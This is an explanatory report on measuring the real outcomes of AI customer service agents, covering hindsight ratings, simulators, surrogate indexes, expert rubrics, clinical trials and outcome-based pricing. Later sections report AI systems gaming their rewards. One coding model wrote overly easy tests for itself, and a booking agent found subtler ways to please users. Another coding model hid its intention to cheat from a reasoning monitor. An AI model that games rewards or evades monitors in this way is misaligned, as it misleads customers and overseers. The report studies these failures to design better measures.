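Fund A is the better choice because it offers the same chances of £110 and £120 as Fund B, and a slightly higher top payment. But B pays more in two of the three cases. Customers who compare the results afterwards will usually wish they had bought B, so an agent that recommends B could get better hindsight ratings.

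The economist Loewenfeld ran an experiment with a choice like this. One person chose between two gambles for another, who saw the choice and the result and then decided whether to pay a bonus. The people deciding on bonuses preferred the better gamble themselves, but the worse gamble was more likely to earn a bonus. The choosers expected this, and most picked the better gamble anyway. The more strategic choosers were more likely to pick the worse one when they thought it would earn a bonus. A training algorithm could produce the same behavior without strategic insight, because it reinforces whatever advice earned higher ratings.

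A simulator can remove much of the luck by running the same choice many times and averaging the benefit. For the travel insurer, that average would include a loss of 5% of £4,000, or £200, for each misled customer. The firm would then train its agent on a calculated outcome instead of a rating.

### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes don't give the agent a reason to deceive, because the agent can't influence them. Their results offer some support for this. Average utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12 when they used Llama-2-7B itself as the simulator, although it was less accurate than the larger model.

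But an agent can benefit from a simulator's mistakes even if it has no influence over the simulator's predictions. If the simulator consistently underestimates how often an insurer refuses claims on a certain policy, customers who buy that policy will appear to do well, and training will favour recommending it.

Long-term products leave more room for such mistakes. Liang and colleagues show that if customers see only the first N periods of results, the error in comparing two agents is at most

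γᴺ⁺¹ × R / (1 − γ),

where R is the range of possible benefits in one period and γ is the weight given to each period compared with the one before. With yearly periods and γ = 0.95, showing customers ten years of results shrinks this maximum error by only about 40%. A simulator can produce 30 years of results immediately, but it has to predict markets, health and the customer's own behaviour over that time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not be enough for complex, multi-stage decisions.

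The simulated customers are another source of error. Zhou and colleagues scored 31 AI models from 0 to 100 on how closely they resembled real people using a service agent. The best model scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The simulated customers tended to give all their information at once and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing customers, except among OpenAI's models.

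Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

In *RLHS*, simulated customers made the same choices as people 95% of the time, but each had one stated requirement and at most three products to choose from. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) found that simulated customers and people chose different products in longer shopping conversations. AI judges in that study agreed well with people about whether the task had succeeded, but overestimated how satisfied and helped people felt. A firm could probably trust a simulated customer to check whether a product has 8K resolution, but not to predict whether a worried investor will sell after a market fall.

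### Regret in real ratings

Real users also give lower ratings when they regret following an agent's advice, but not if they remain unaware of the problem. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. It used AI classifiers to find conversations in which Claude might have distorted the user's beliefs or made personal decisions for them.

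Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, often to a partner or relative, and then returned to say they regretted it. Conversations in which users acted on advice in this way got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief got more thumbs-up than average. Most of those users still held the belief, so they didn't regret adopting it.

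The study is observational, so it can't show how the same users would have rated different replies. But it suggests that waiting improves ratings only if customers learn something in the meantime.

### Asking about the agent and the result separately

An overall rating mixes several judgements, so a firm might learn more by asking separately about the agent's conduct and the result. Hong and Potteiger tested separate scores at the consumer-goods firm where some customers gave full marks even though their problem hadn't been solved. They used GPT-4.1 to estimate five scores from each conversation: overall satisfaction, satisfaction with the agent, satisfaction with the result, satisfaction with the product, and effort. They instructed it to score the agent regardless of whether the problem was solved, and the result regardless of how pleasant the agent was.

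Separate scores for the agent and the outcome can explain some surprising ratings. The researchers read 83 conversations in which the model's overall estimate differed from the customer's rating by at least two points. In 29 of them, the problem was unsolved but the customer was happy with how the agent had handled it, and the model's score for the agent was close to the customer's rating. A firm with both scores could see that the agent had been helpful but the problem was still unsolved.

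For most conversations, though, the scores moved together, with a correlation of 0.84 between satisfaction with the agent and satisfaction with the result, and 0.94 between satisfaction with the result and overall satisfaction. Adding the separate scores to the overall one didn't help predict customers' own ratings. Part of the overlap may arise because a single model assigned every score from the same text. Customers who answered separate questions might distinguish more clearly between the agent and the result, or they might give a likeable agent high marks for everything.

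In 23 of the 83 conversations, the model also gave a high score to a polite, fluent assistant that hadn't finished the task, a mistake the customers didn't make. One customer asked where to buy a 1.8 kg pack and received more general guidance. The model predicted a rating of 4, and the customer gave 1. Hong and Potteiger suggest adding a score for whether the customer's specific task was completed.

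Asking customers separately about the result still can't reveal a failure they don't know about. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, participants called most of the failed conversations successful, even though the survey had separate answers for a failed task and for a request that company policy didn't allow.

A firm can combine better wording with later timing. A week after a refund request, it could ask "Has the money reached your account?" Like the better patient experience questions, this question is about what happened. Most customers could answer it accurately, and their feelings about the agent would affect their answers less.

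An insurer could ask customers what they believe their policy covers. If the travel insurer asked "does your policy cover your illness?" after each chat and compared the answers with the policy, it could find the false reassurance before anyone travelled. Even if only 6% of customers replied, the replies would include about 12 of the 200 who were misled. A survey after the trips would have to reach some of the ten who fell ill to find the same error.

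None of these studies tested such a question, and it works only where the firm has the correct answer. A bank could ask customers what annual fee they will pay on a new fund and check their answers, but it has no record of whether the fund was right for them.

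## How can a firm measure outcomes that arrive late?

A firm can often learn what happened to customers from its own records, without asking them. Some records are available within seconds, but a pension provider may wait decades for the ones it cares about most. To get an answer sooner, it can predict late results from early ones or have experts judge the advice itself.

### What each record catches

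| Record | Typical delay | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked change in the account | Seconds | A refund or booking that the agent promised but never made | Correct changes that were bad for the customer |
| Repeat contact | Days | Problems the customer has noticed and still wants solved | Customers who gave up or don't know that anything is wrong |
| Reversals and complaints | Months | Cancelled policies, returned products and overturned decisions | Customers who never question a bad product or decision |
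| Money, health or claims | Years | The result itself | Whether the agent caused it |

The result of an account check depends on how the check defines success. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents at Dialpad, a business communications company, with a looser check than τ²-bench uses. An agent passed if it called every required tool, recovered from any call to a tool it didn't have, and ended the conversation. Ministral-8B, a small open-weight model, passed 86.8% of the time. Five AI judges, which also assessed whether the model had solved the problem and followed procedure, passed it only 10.8% of the time on average.

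Repeat contact, which Alibaba measured over seven days, works best for problems that customers notice quickly. Reversals, such as cancelled policies, take longer to appear and are harder to interpret. A customer may cancel only because their plans changed, so a firm should compare cancellation rates between agents instead of counting every cancellation as a failure.

For results that take years, the firm needs to record which version of the agent handled each conversation and link that to the customer's later records.

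### Separating the agent's effect from luck

Because A/B tests assign customers at random, a firm can keep comparing the two groups for years after the test ends, at little cost. The comparison gets weaker if both groups later deal with the same agents, because those conversations affect the outcome too.

Without random assignment, a firm has to adjust for risk, which means comparing similar customers or cases. Suppose one agent handles 900 simple claims and 100 complex ones, and customers later overturn 2% of its simple decisions and 20% of its complex ones. A second agent handles 500 of each, with rates of 1% and 16%. The second agent does better on both kinds of claim, but its overall rate is 8.5%, compared with 3.8% for the first. With the same even mix of claims, the first agent's rate would have been 11%. The firm can adjust only for differences it has recorded.

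Luck can affect the results of even a large randomised test. If one agent recommends more shares than another and the market booms, all its customers do better, so adding more customers doesn't average out the luck. A firm can judge the advice by what was knowable when the agent gave it. For example, an agent that tells someone to keep next year's house deposit in a savings account has given good advice even if shares then rise by 20%. Reviewers should see the customer's circumstances on the day but not the later result.

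### Predicting late results from early ones

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe a way to combine several early measures into a prediction of a late one. A firm first uses the records of past customers, whose late results it already has, to calculate

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

Here Y is the late outcome, S is the set of early measures and X is the customer's background. The surrogate index μ is the average late outcome among past customers with the same early results and background. The firm then runs a randomised test of a new agent, and estimates its long-term effect as

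average index with the new agent − average index with the old agent.

If the relationship is linear, the firm can multiply the agent's effect on each early measure by that measure's weight in the past data, and add up the results. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a new debt agent will help more customers clear their debts within two years. In past records, customers who paid the first instalment on time were 20 percentage points more likely to clear their debts, and those with no missed payments after three months were 40 points more likely, with the other measure held constant. In the test, the new agent raises the first measure by 10 points and the second by 5. The predicted effect is

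0.20 × 10 + 0.40 × 5 = 4 percentage points,

or 40 more customers in every 1,000 clearing their debts.

The method relies on three assumptions:

- **Unconfoundedness:** the customers of the two agents are comparable, which random assignment ensures.
- **Surrogacy:** the agent affects the late outcome only through the early measures. This would fail if the agent persuaded customers to make their first payments by borrowing elsewhere.
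- **Comparability:** the early measures predict the late outcome as well for new customers as they did for past ones. A recession could break this link.

Using several early measures makes surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues describe an advertiser that predicts purchases from clicks. Clicks may have predicted purchases when the adverts were informative, but clickbait raises clicks without making anyone want the product. Also measuring time spent on the website would reveal some of the difference. Similarly, a debt agent could get more customers to make a first payment just by making it tiny, and the three-month record would help to reveal this.

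Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from one location, Riverside, and used three other locations to learn how early employment, earnings and benefits predicted later results. Data from the first six quarters produced estimates close to the programme's actual effects over nine years.

Online platforms have found similar methods useful. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results after 63 days in 200 A/B tests at Netflix. The two led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. Many of those agreements were probably about changes with no clear effect at either point, and the predictions missed at least a fifth of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified launching.

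*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that an early benefit rarely turns into a later harm. The exceptions included changes to content quality and games that pushed players too hard to spend, which raised revenue at first but drove players away. Service agents that reassure or upsell customers look worryingly similar to these exceptions. The platforms were also mostly predicting engagement and revenue, which can continue even when the outcome is bad, because a customer happy with a worthless policy may renew it every year.

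Past records can also mislead. Careful people tend to pay the first instalment on time and to clear their debts, so part of the 20-point difference may reflect their habits, which the agent doesn't change. A 21-month experiment on advertising at the internet radio service Pandora showed that estimates from ordinary user data sometimes had the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, and that even a few help a firm check its predictions.

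### Asking experts instead

Some outcomes never become visible. For example, a bank can't observe how a customer would have fared with a different pension. Experts can judge the advice instead, as ASIC's analysts did with retirement plans.

The best-known version for AI is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 realistic health conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion carries positive or negative points and that a grader marks whether the answer meets it.

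An insurer could write similar criteria for a customer's question about something the policy excludes. It might give 10 points for stating the exclusion, 4 for explaining how to get other cover, and −10 for saying that the policy will pay. An answer that states the exclusion but suggests no alternative would score 10 out of a possible 14, while one that falsely assures the customer they are covered would score −10, however warm and fluent it was.

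Once experts have written the criteria, an AI model can apply them cheaply. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in search results, against 41,180 HealthBench criteria. About 30% of the criteria described content an answer should avoid.

GPT-4.1's verdicts match those of doctors about as well as doctors' verdicts match each other, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. But *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) reports that pairs of physicians agreed only 55% to 75% of the time, and that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

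Agreement between experts also varies with the agent they are judging. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had two groups of physicians apply the same criteria to answers from 11 models. Agreement between the groups ranged from 0.71 to 0.84 depending on the model, where 1 is perfect agreement. Experts may find it even harder to judge a whole conversation. In *DischargeBench* (2026), which tests AI agents that explain discharge instructions to hospital patients, two physicians gave most conversations 4 or 5 but could not reliably rank them. They had only 20 conversations in common, so a larger sample might have shown more agreement.

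The newer HealthBench Professional covers consultations, documentation and medical research. GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0, while doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Such scores measure the quality of an answer, not whether it helped the patient.

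### Fewer errors in Nairobi's clinics

Researchers at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, measured both clinical errors and patients' recovery. Penda's AI Consult tool, which ran on GPT-4o, checked clinicians' notes during a visit and warned them of possible mistakes. The tool was not an AI service agent, because it did not interact with patients, but few other AI tools have been tested at this scale for their effects on both errors and outcomes.

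*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool, which Penda had randomly assigned to about half of its clinicians. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The drop in treatment errors amounted to about one fewer in every 14 visits.

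The physicians agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors. They didn't know who had the tool, so their disagreements should have made the difference between the groups harder to detect rather than created it. OpenAI funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

Eight days after a visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 61% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

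A second study followed patients much more closely. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinicians and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and lost touch with only about 1% of them. Six Kenyan family physicians, who didn't know which group each patient was in, decided which cases counted as treatment failure. Treatment failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

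| Measure | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult | Adjusted comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate treatment plan | – | – | Odds 71% higher with AI |
| Median satisfaction (out of 5) | 4 | 4 | No difference |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | Odds 23% lower with AI, not significant |

The last row shows how much adjustment can matter. Treatment failure was slightly more common in the AI group, but the estimate favoured the tool after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. The mix of clinics was quite different in the two groups. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it.

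If Penda had measured only satisfaction, it would have found no benefit. The experts' reviews showed better care, but the trial couldn't establish whether more patients recovered as a result. Most patients would have recovered anyway, and clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of the serious warnings that the experts reviewed. Two weeks may also have been too short for some benefits to appear.

### Rare harms need large trials or targeted audits

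The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

people in each group. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which takes about 2,300 patients per group. They aimed for 9,000 in total, partly because patients who share a clinician tend to have similar results. Their best estimate of the tool's benefit was only five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 per group, even without allowing for shared clinicians. For modest effects on rarer events such as death or hospital admission, the researchers cite an estimate of more than 100,000 patients.

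The travel insurer from the earlier example has the same problem. Suppose its current agent falsely reassures 10% of customers whose policy excludes their illness, and a new version falsely reassures 20%. One customer in five has such a policy, and 5% of those misled fall ill abroad. The current agent therefore causes one refused claim per 1,000 customers and the new version causes two. To detect the difference from claims, the insurer would need about 23,500 customers per version and would have to wait for them to travel.

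The insurer could instead audit only conversations with customers whose policy excludes their illness, and check each answer against the policy. It would then be comparing rates of 10% and 20%, so about 200 conversations per version would be enough. It can find these conversations easily because it knows what each policy excludes. Choosing which conversations to audit is harder in financial advice, where the firm may not know which customers are most at risk.

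### Training for later well-being

These measures could also guide training, though an agent may learn to exploit them. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies offer at least one mode optimised for users' long-term well-being instead of immediate approval. Users would opt in and could choose an assistant that carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them. Days or weeks later, the company would ask them about matters such as regret or progress towards a goal.

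The proposal describes three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first signal rewards a single reply for behaviour that psychologists link to well-being, such as offering support without endorsing a doubtful belief. The second uses a model to predict the eventual outcome from part of a conversation, much as a surrogate index does. The third compares whole conversations by their later results and favours those that led to less regret.

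Anderson and colleagues discuss the objections that follow-ups may be sparse, biased and intrusive, and that a company that decides what is good for people may become paternalistic. They reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which affects people's lives with little scrutiny, and that users should be able to see the objective and override the assistant. They acknowledge that defaults and labels could still steer people.

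The proposal concerns personal advice and includes no test results. A bank could measure some outcomes more easily, since it can see missed payments without asking the customer. But customers who opt in to a mode that challenges them may differ from those who don't, so the bank would still need a randomised comparison to learn whether the mode helped.

### Scoring a bank's triage agent

A firm can start more modestly by scoring several things at once. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at NatWest, a UK bank, that questions customers about suspicious payments and classifies each case as fraud, a scam or a dispute. The correct answers came from past cases. In about 3,000 simulated conversations based on real phone calls, the GPT-5 version was 30.6% more accurate than the bank's old phone menu.

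The bank's experts also played customers and gave yes-or-no verdicts on satisfaction, empathy, compliance with financial rules and other qualities. Satisfaction and compliance both exceeded the bank's threshold of 75% to 80%. Accuracy was scored separately, so a wrong classification would show up even if the conversation was pleasant.

The satisfaction scores came from bank staff rather than scam victims, so real customers might be less satisfied. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 79% to 92% of the time on compliance, factual accuracy and similar qualities, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration. On a yes-or-no question, 60% agreement may be little better than chance. The bank could therefore automate much of its compliance checking but would need people to judge how customers feel. It would also have to follow cases to the end to learn whether better routing helped customers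 recover their money.

### A scorecard for an insurance agent

Suppose the travel insurer randomly assigns 10,000 customers to its current agent and 10,000 to a new version. These invented results show what it might know after three months.

| Measure | Available after | Current agent | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean satisfaction rating (out of 5) | Same day | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Requested changes found in the account | Same day | 96% | 97% |
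| Correct answers in an audit of 400 customers whose policy excludes their illness | One week | 98% | 91% |
| Customers who get in touch again about the same problem | One week | 12% | 10% |
| Cancellations and complaints | Three months | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Refused claims that contradict the agent's answer | One year | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The new version's wrong answers could cost customers more than the current agent's, even though it does better on four of the five available measures and a simple average could favour it. If 2,000 of its 10,000 customers have a policy that excludes their illness, it misleads about 180 of them. About nine of those will fall ill abroad and lose a total of £36,000. With the current agent, two customers would lose a total of £8,000.

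The insurer should therefore require a minimum rate of correct answers, perhaps 97%, and use satisfaction to choose only among versions that meet it. It would keep the current agent for now. It can still examine why customers rated the new version higher, looking for improvements in tone or speed that don't depend on false reassurance. It can also check the rest of the new version's answers about excluded illnesses and warn misled customers before they travel.

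## Can outcome measures be gamed too?

Outcome measures can fail in much the same way as satisfaction ratings, because people and AI agents can improve a recorded result without helping the customer. Some vendors of AI service agents already charge by outcome, and several count a customer who stops replying as a success.

### When silence counts as a resolution

Vendors of customer service software used to charge for each employee who used it, but many now charge for each request their AI agent resolves. Zendesk's chief executive says AI agents resolve 80% to 90% of requests at the company's most advanced customers (Tutova, 2026, *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service*). OpenAI also lets some major customers pay only when its AI completes a task, according to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*.

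In principle, this gives the vendor a reason to solve problems, but a lot depends on the definition of "resolved". The table compares the rules from Fin, Zendesk and HubSpot (in *Understand the customer agent*) with those a Salesforce executive gave Martin (in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*).

| Vendor | Price per resolution | When silence counts as a resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Fin | $0.99 | 24 hours after the agent's last answer |
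| Salesforce | $2 | After two hours in a chat or ten minutes on a call |
| HubSpot | Paid in credits | 72 hours after the customer's last message |
| Zendesk | $1.50 to $2 | After 72 hours, if a language model that reads the chat agrees |

Fin states that it bills the firm $0.99 if a frustrated customer just leaves after getting an answer. It cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help. Salesforce advertises that firms "only pay when it works", but one of its executives told Martin that when a customer closes the tab, "we have no visibility into why". At HubSpot, a complaint that arrives after the 72 hours doesn't change the result.

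Suppose a vendor charges $0.99 per resolution and counts a chat as resolved if the customer either confirms that the problem is solved or goes quiet after an answer. Out of 1,000 chats, 300 customers confirm, 400 go quiet, and 300 ask for a person. The vendor reports a resolution rate of 70% and bills $693. If half of the quiet customers gave up, the true rate is 50% and the firm has paid $198 for failures.

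The vendor could earn even more by making it harder to reach a person. If 100 of the customers who wanted a person gave up, the reported rate would rise to 80% and the bill would rise by $99, even though the agent had solved no more problems. The vendors' rules don't show that any vendor does this, and a firm that noticed could switch vendors.

Companies cannot easily tell how many quiet customers have given up. Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers*, studied chats with human staff in which customers wrote a message while queuing and then nothing more. These made up 22% of conversations on average across 17 companies. At one US telecoms company, a text-analysis model classified the customer as having left before anyone answered in about half of these chats. As far as the researchers know, every company counts such customers as served.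 An AI agent that replies at once should lose fewer customers to waiting, but customers also leave when an answer is useless.

Pricing can also discourage useful behaviour. If the customer never replies, Fin charges for an answer but not for a clarifying question. This protects firms from paying for unfinished chats, but an agent trained to maximise billable resolutions could learn to answer too soon, as Meta's chatbot learned to ask fewer questions when trained on hearts.

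Passing a chat to a person can cost the vendor money too, even when it helps the customer. At Alibaba, when workers chose to take over a chat from the AI, customers were 3.2 percentage points less likely to get in touch again than in comparable chats handled entirely by people. Wang and colleagues found only weak statistical evidence for the difference. Under its automated-resolution pricing, Zendesk earns nothing when an employee has to finish the chat. Its newer plan, still in early access, removes that reason to avoid handovers by charging for a resolved issue whether AI, a person or both resolved it.

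Zendesk's language-model check should also catch some failures. Atlassian's *About AI agent resolutions* describes a similar check, with charges due to start on December 3, 2026. A model that reads the conversation can detect an evasive answer, but not whether a promised refund reached the customer's account.

### Surgeons and the sickest patients

Anyone ranked by results has a reason to avoid difficult cases. In December 1990, New York began publishing hospitals' death rates after heart bypass surgery, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, but used only recorded characteristics. A surgeon who examines patients can tell that some are sicker than their records suggest, and can improve a ranking by turning them away.

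*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared trends in these two states with trends elsewhere between 1987 and 1994, using the records of older Medicare patients. It looked separately at everyone who had bypass surgery and everyone admitted with a heart attack, whether or not they had surgery. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, but hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. A change in results across all heart attack patients is therefore much more likely to reflect the care they received.

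| Group | What changed after publication, relative to other states |
|---|---|
| Surgery patients | Hospital spending in the year before surgery, a sign of illness, fell by 4% to 5% |
| Surgery patients | Deaths within a year fell by about 1 percentage point |
| All heart attack patients | Deaths within a year rose by 0.45 points, which was borderline significant |
| Sicker heart attack patients | Readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 points, from a base of 9.4% |

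Dranove and colleagues attribute the fall in surgical deaths after death rates were published to a shift towards healthier patients. Looking only at surgery patients would therefore have given the impression that publication saved lives. Heart attack patients became more likely to have bypass surgery, but only if they hadn't been in hospital the previous year. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, the main alternative for reopening blocked arteries. In an earlier survey the researchers cite, 63% of heart surgeons said they had accepted only healthier candidates because of the published rankings.

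Publication also had some benefits. Sicker patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues caution that their data cover at most the first four years, and that the long-run effects could be positive. Only two states published such figures, so other changes in those states could have affected the results. But the rise in heart failure among sicker patients remained when the researchers compared those two states only with three neighbouring states.

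Later evidence is mixed. *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* (Kelham, Wragg and Jones, 2019) notes that reviews find mostly positive effects on patients, possibly including fewer deaths, but that individual studies vary widely. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) finds modest improvements in some outcomes, but also signs that surgeons avoid high-risk cases. The heart surgery evidence is a reason to check who is missing from the figures, not a reason to stop measuring outcomes.

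A travel insurer could make the same mistake if it scored its sales agent by the share of policyholders whose claims it later refused. The agent could improve its score by discouraging people with existing illnesses from buying any policy, even one that would cover them. To detect this, the insurer could assign customers to agents at random and track every customer, including those who bought nothing, gave up or moved to a human employee.

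### Rewarding results or approving each step

Surgeons knew which patients might hurt their rankings, but an AI agent can learn a similar strategy in training without anyone planning it. If a developer rewards an agent for having few refusals overturned, the agent can earn the reward by refusing correctly or by discouraging appeals.

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, have proposed rewarding actions that an informed overseer approves of. *Approval-directed agents* (Paul Christiano, 2014) describes an agent that estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Such an agent has a reason to avoid a method its overseer would hate, even when that method would produce a better result, whereas an agent that pursues a goal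 may use the method as long as it works.

Approval in this sense is very different from a customer's rating of a chat. Christiano's overseer judges a particular action, with time to think and possibly help from other AI systems. At an insurer, the equivalent would be a claims specialist who checks a draft refusal against the policy before the customer sees it. Evidence that customers misjudge agents therefore doesn't show that a specialist's approval would fail.

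*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022), from the research organisation Ought, recommends dividing a task into steps that people can understand and supervising those steps, instead of training a system on the final result alone. This can work where results arrive too late or never, as with long-range forecasts. It also leaves a capable system less room to find a harmful shortcut. A bank could check its pension agent's steps much as ASIC's analysts checked retirement advice.

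Supervising steps has had some success in mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato and colleagues (2022) trained language models on school maths problems. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers as feedback on each step, but more of those correct answers came from faulty reasoning. An agent giving financial advice can go wrong in the same way if it recommends a suitable fund for a bad reason and then applies that reasoning to the next customer.

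Google DeepMind's *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea into a training method. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow it:

rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. MONA instead credits the action with

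rₜ + aₜ,

where aₜ is the overseer's approval. The overseer can consider how useful the action is likely to be later, but the training algorithm doesn't pass later rewards back to it. An agent therefore gains nothing from setting up a future reward in a way the overseer doesn't value.

Suppose an insurer's agent writes a refusal letter and later earns 1 point unless the customer successfully appeals. Successful appeals follow 10% of clear letters and 2% of confusing ones. If later points count in full (γ = 1), ordinary training credits a clear letter with 0.90 points on average and a confusing letter with 0.98, so it reinforces confusing letters. With MONA, the later point doesn't affect the letter's score. If a reviewer gives the clear letter 0.9 for approval and the confusing one 0.3, training favours the clear letter.

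One of DeepMind's experiments used a programming task with a similar weakness. A language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy, which earned it more reward while the actual quality of its code suffered. With MONA training, an overseer scored the tests, regardless of whether the later code passed them. The model did not learn to write overly easy tests, and its code was better.

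MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, for example by writing a refusal that fools the reviewer. If reviewers base their approval on how things later turned out, the incentive to cheat across several steps returns. Reviewers will also give a good long-term plan a low score if they can't see its value, so MONA may reduce performance. DeepMind's experiments used small, artificial tasks and did not test a deployed service agent.

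### When the customer wants something else

Even an accurately measured outcome may not be the one a customer wants. A 70-year-old woman might ask her bank's agent to help her withdraw £20,000 to visit her daughter in Australia. If the money stayed invested and grew by 3% a year, it would be worth about £26,900 when she is 80. Scoring the agent on her savings at 80 would reward it for talking her out of the trip, even though she may understand the cost and still prefer to go.

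Health care has harder cases, because an agent scored on survival could press a patient to accept a treatment that would add a few months of life but leave them too ill to enjoy it. Patients are entitled to refuse such treatment, and a firm that optimises their survival is substituting its priorities for theirs. A satisfaction rating, despite its faults, gives some weight to the customer's own view.

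A bank may also benefit from paternalism, since it can earn fees on savings that a customer doesn't spend. In the advice that Choukhmane and colleagues studied, GPT-5.2 already recommended spending too little in retirement, and a measure of how much money customers kept would have rewarded that mistake.

Human advisers who encouraged clients to chase returns served them poorly, but an agent can explain what a decision is likely to cost, check that the customer has understood, and then do as they ask. Scoring the agent's advice is hard because a customer who ignores good advice and one who never received it can end up with the same balance.

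### Keeping outcomes out of training

One reply to these objections is that firms can use outcomes to audit agents but not to train them. An agent that is never rewarded in training for a low number of appeals has no direct incentive to discourage them, so the number of appeals remains more informative. A firm that uses the audit to choose between versions of an agent still creates some pressure to game the measure, but much less than a training algorithm that adjusts the agent after thousands of conversations.

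*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) comes closest to testing this approach in customer service. The researchers trained a support agent with rewards for individual statements. Across 747 conversations, experts found at least one error in 25.9% of those in the control group and 9.3% of those with the trained agent. The largest improvement was a reduction in actions unrelated to what the customer needed. A separate assessment found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 segments. These results suggest that a firm can improve an agent without training it on customer ratings or late outcomes. But the experts judged the quality of the service rather than what later happened to customers, and the comparison did not include an agent trained on outcomes.

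A firm can also combine several measures. An agent that discourages appeals might still fail a check of its refusals against the policy. Alibaba's ratings and repeat contacts also conflicted, so a firm with both would have known to investigate. But some tests of combined measures in training have had discouraging results. When a filter removed its lies, the booking agent in the experiment by Williams and colleagues found a subtler way to please users. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem at OpenAI. When researchers penalised a coding model for written reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it learned to hide the intention and still cheated. A firm should therefore keep at least one good measure out of training.

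The best reply to the autonomy objection is to ask customers for their goals first and judge the agent by those. Clinicians do something similar with goal attainment scaling, which Kiresuk and Sherman introduced for mental health care in 1968. Each patient has their own goals, scored from −2 to +2, where 0 means the expected result. The woman with a daughter in Australia might set the goals of making the trip and still having £10,000 in reserve at 80. An agent that helped her meet both would score well even though her savings had fallen.

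This reply appears to be untested on AI service agents, and an agent could game it too. If the agent helps to write the goals, it may steer customers towards easy ones, much as DeepMind's coding model wrote easy tests for itself. Someone other than the agent should record the goals before the advice begins. Customers also need to be able to change their goals, and the firm should check whether each change was their idea or the agent's.

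## What do regulators require firms to show?

Few regulators require a firm to find out whether its satisfied customers are getting poor outcomes. Most rules require firms to disclose certain facts, give suitable advice or let customers reach a person. The main exception is the UK's Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to monitor their customers' outcomes.

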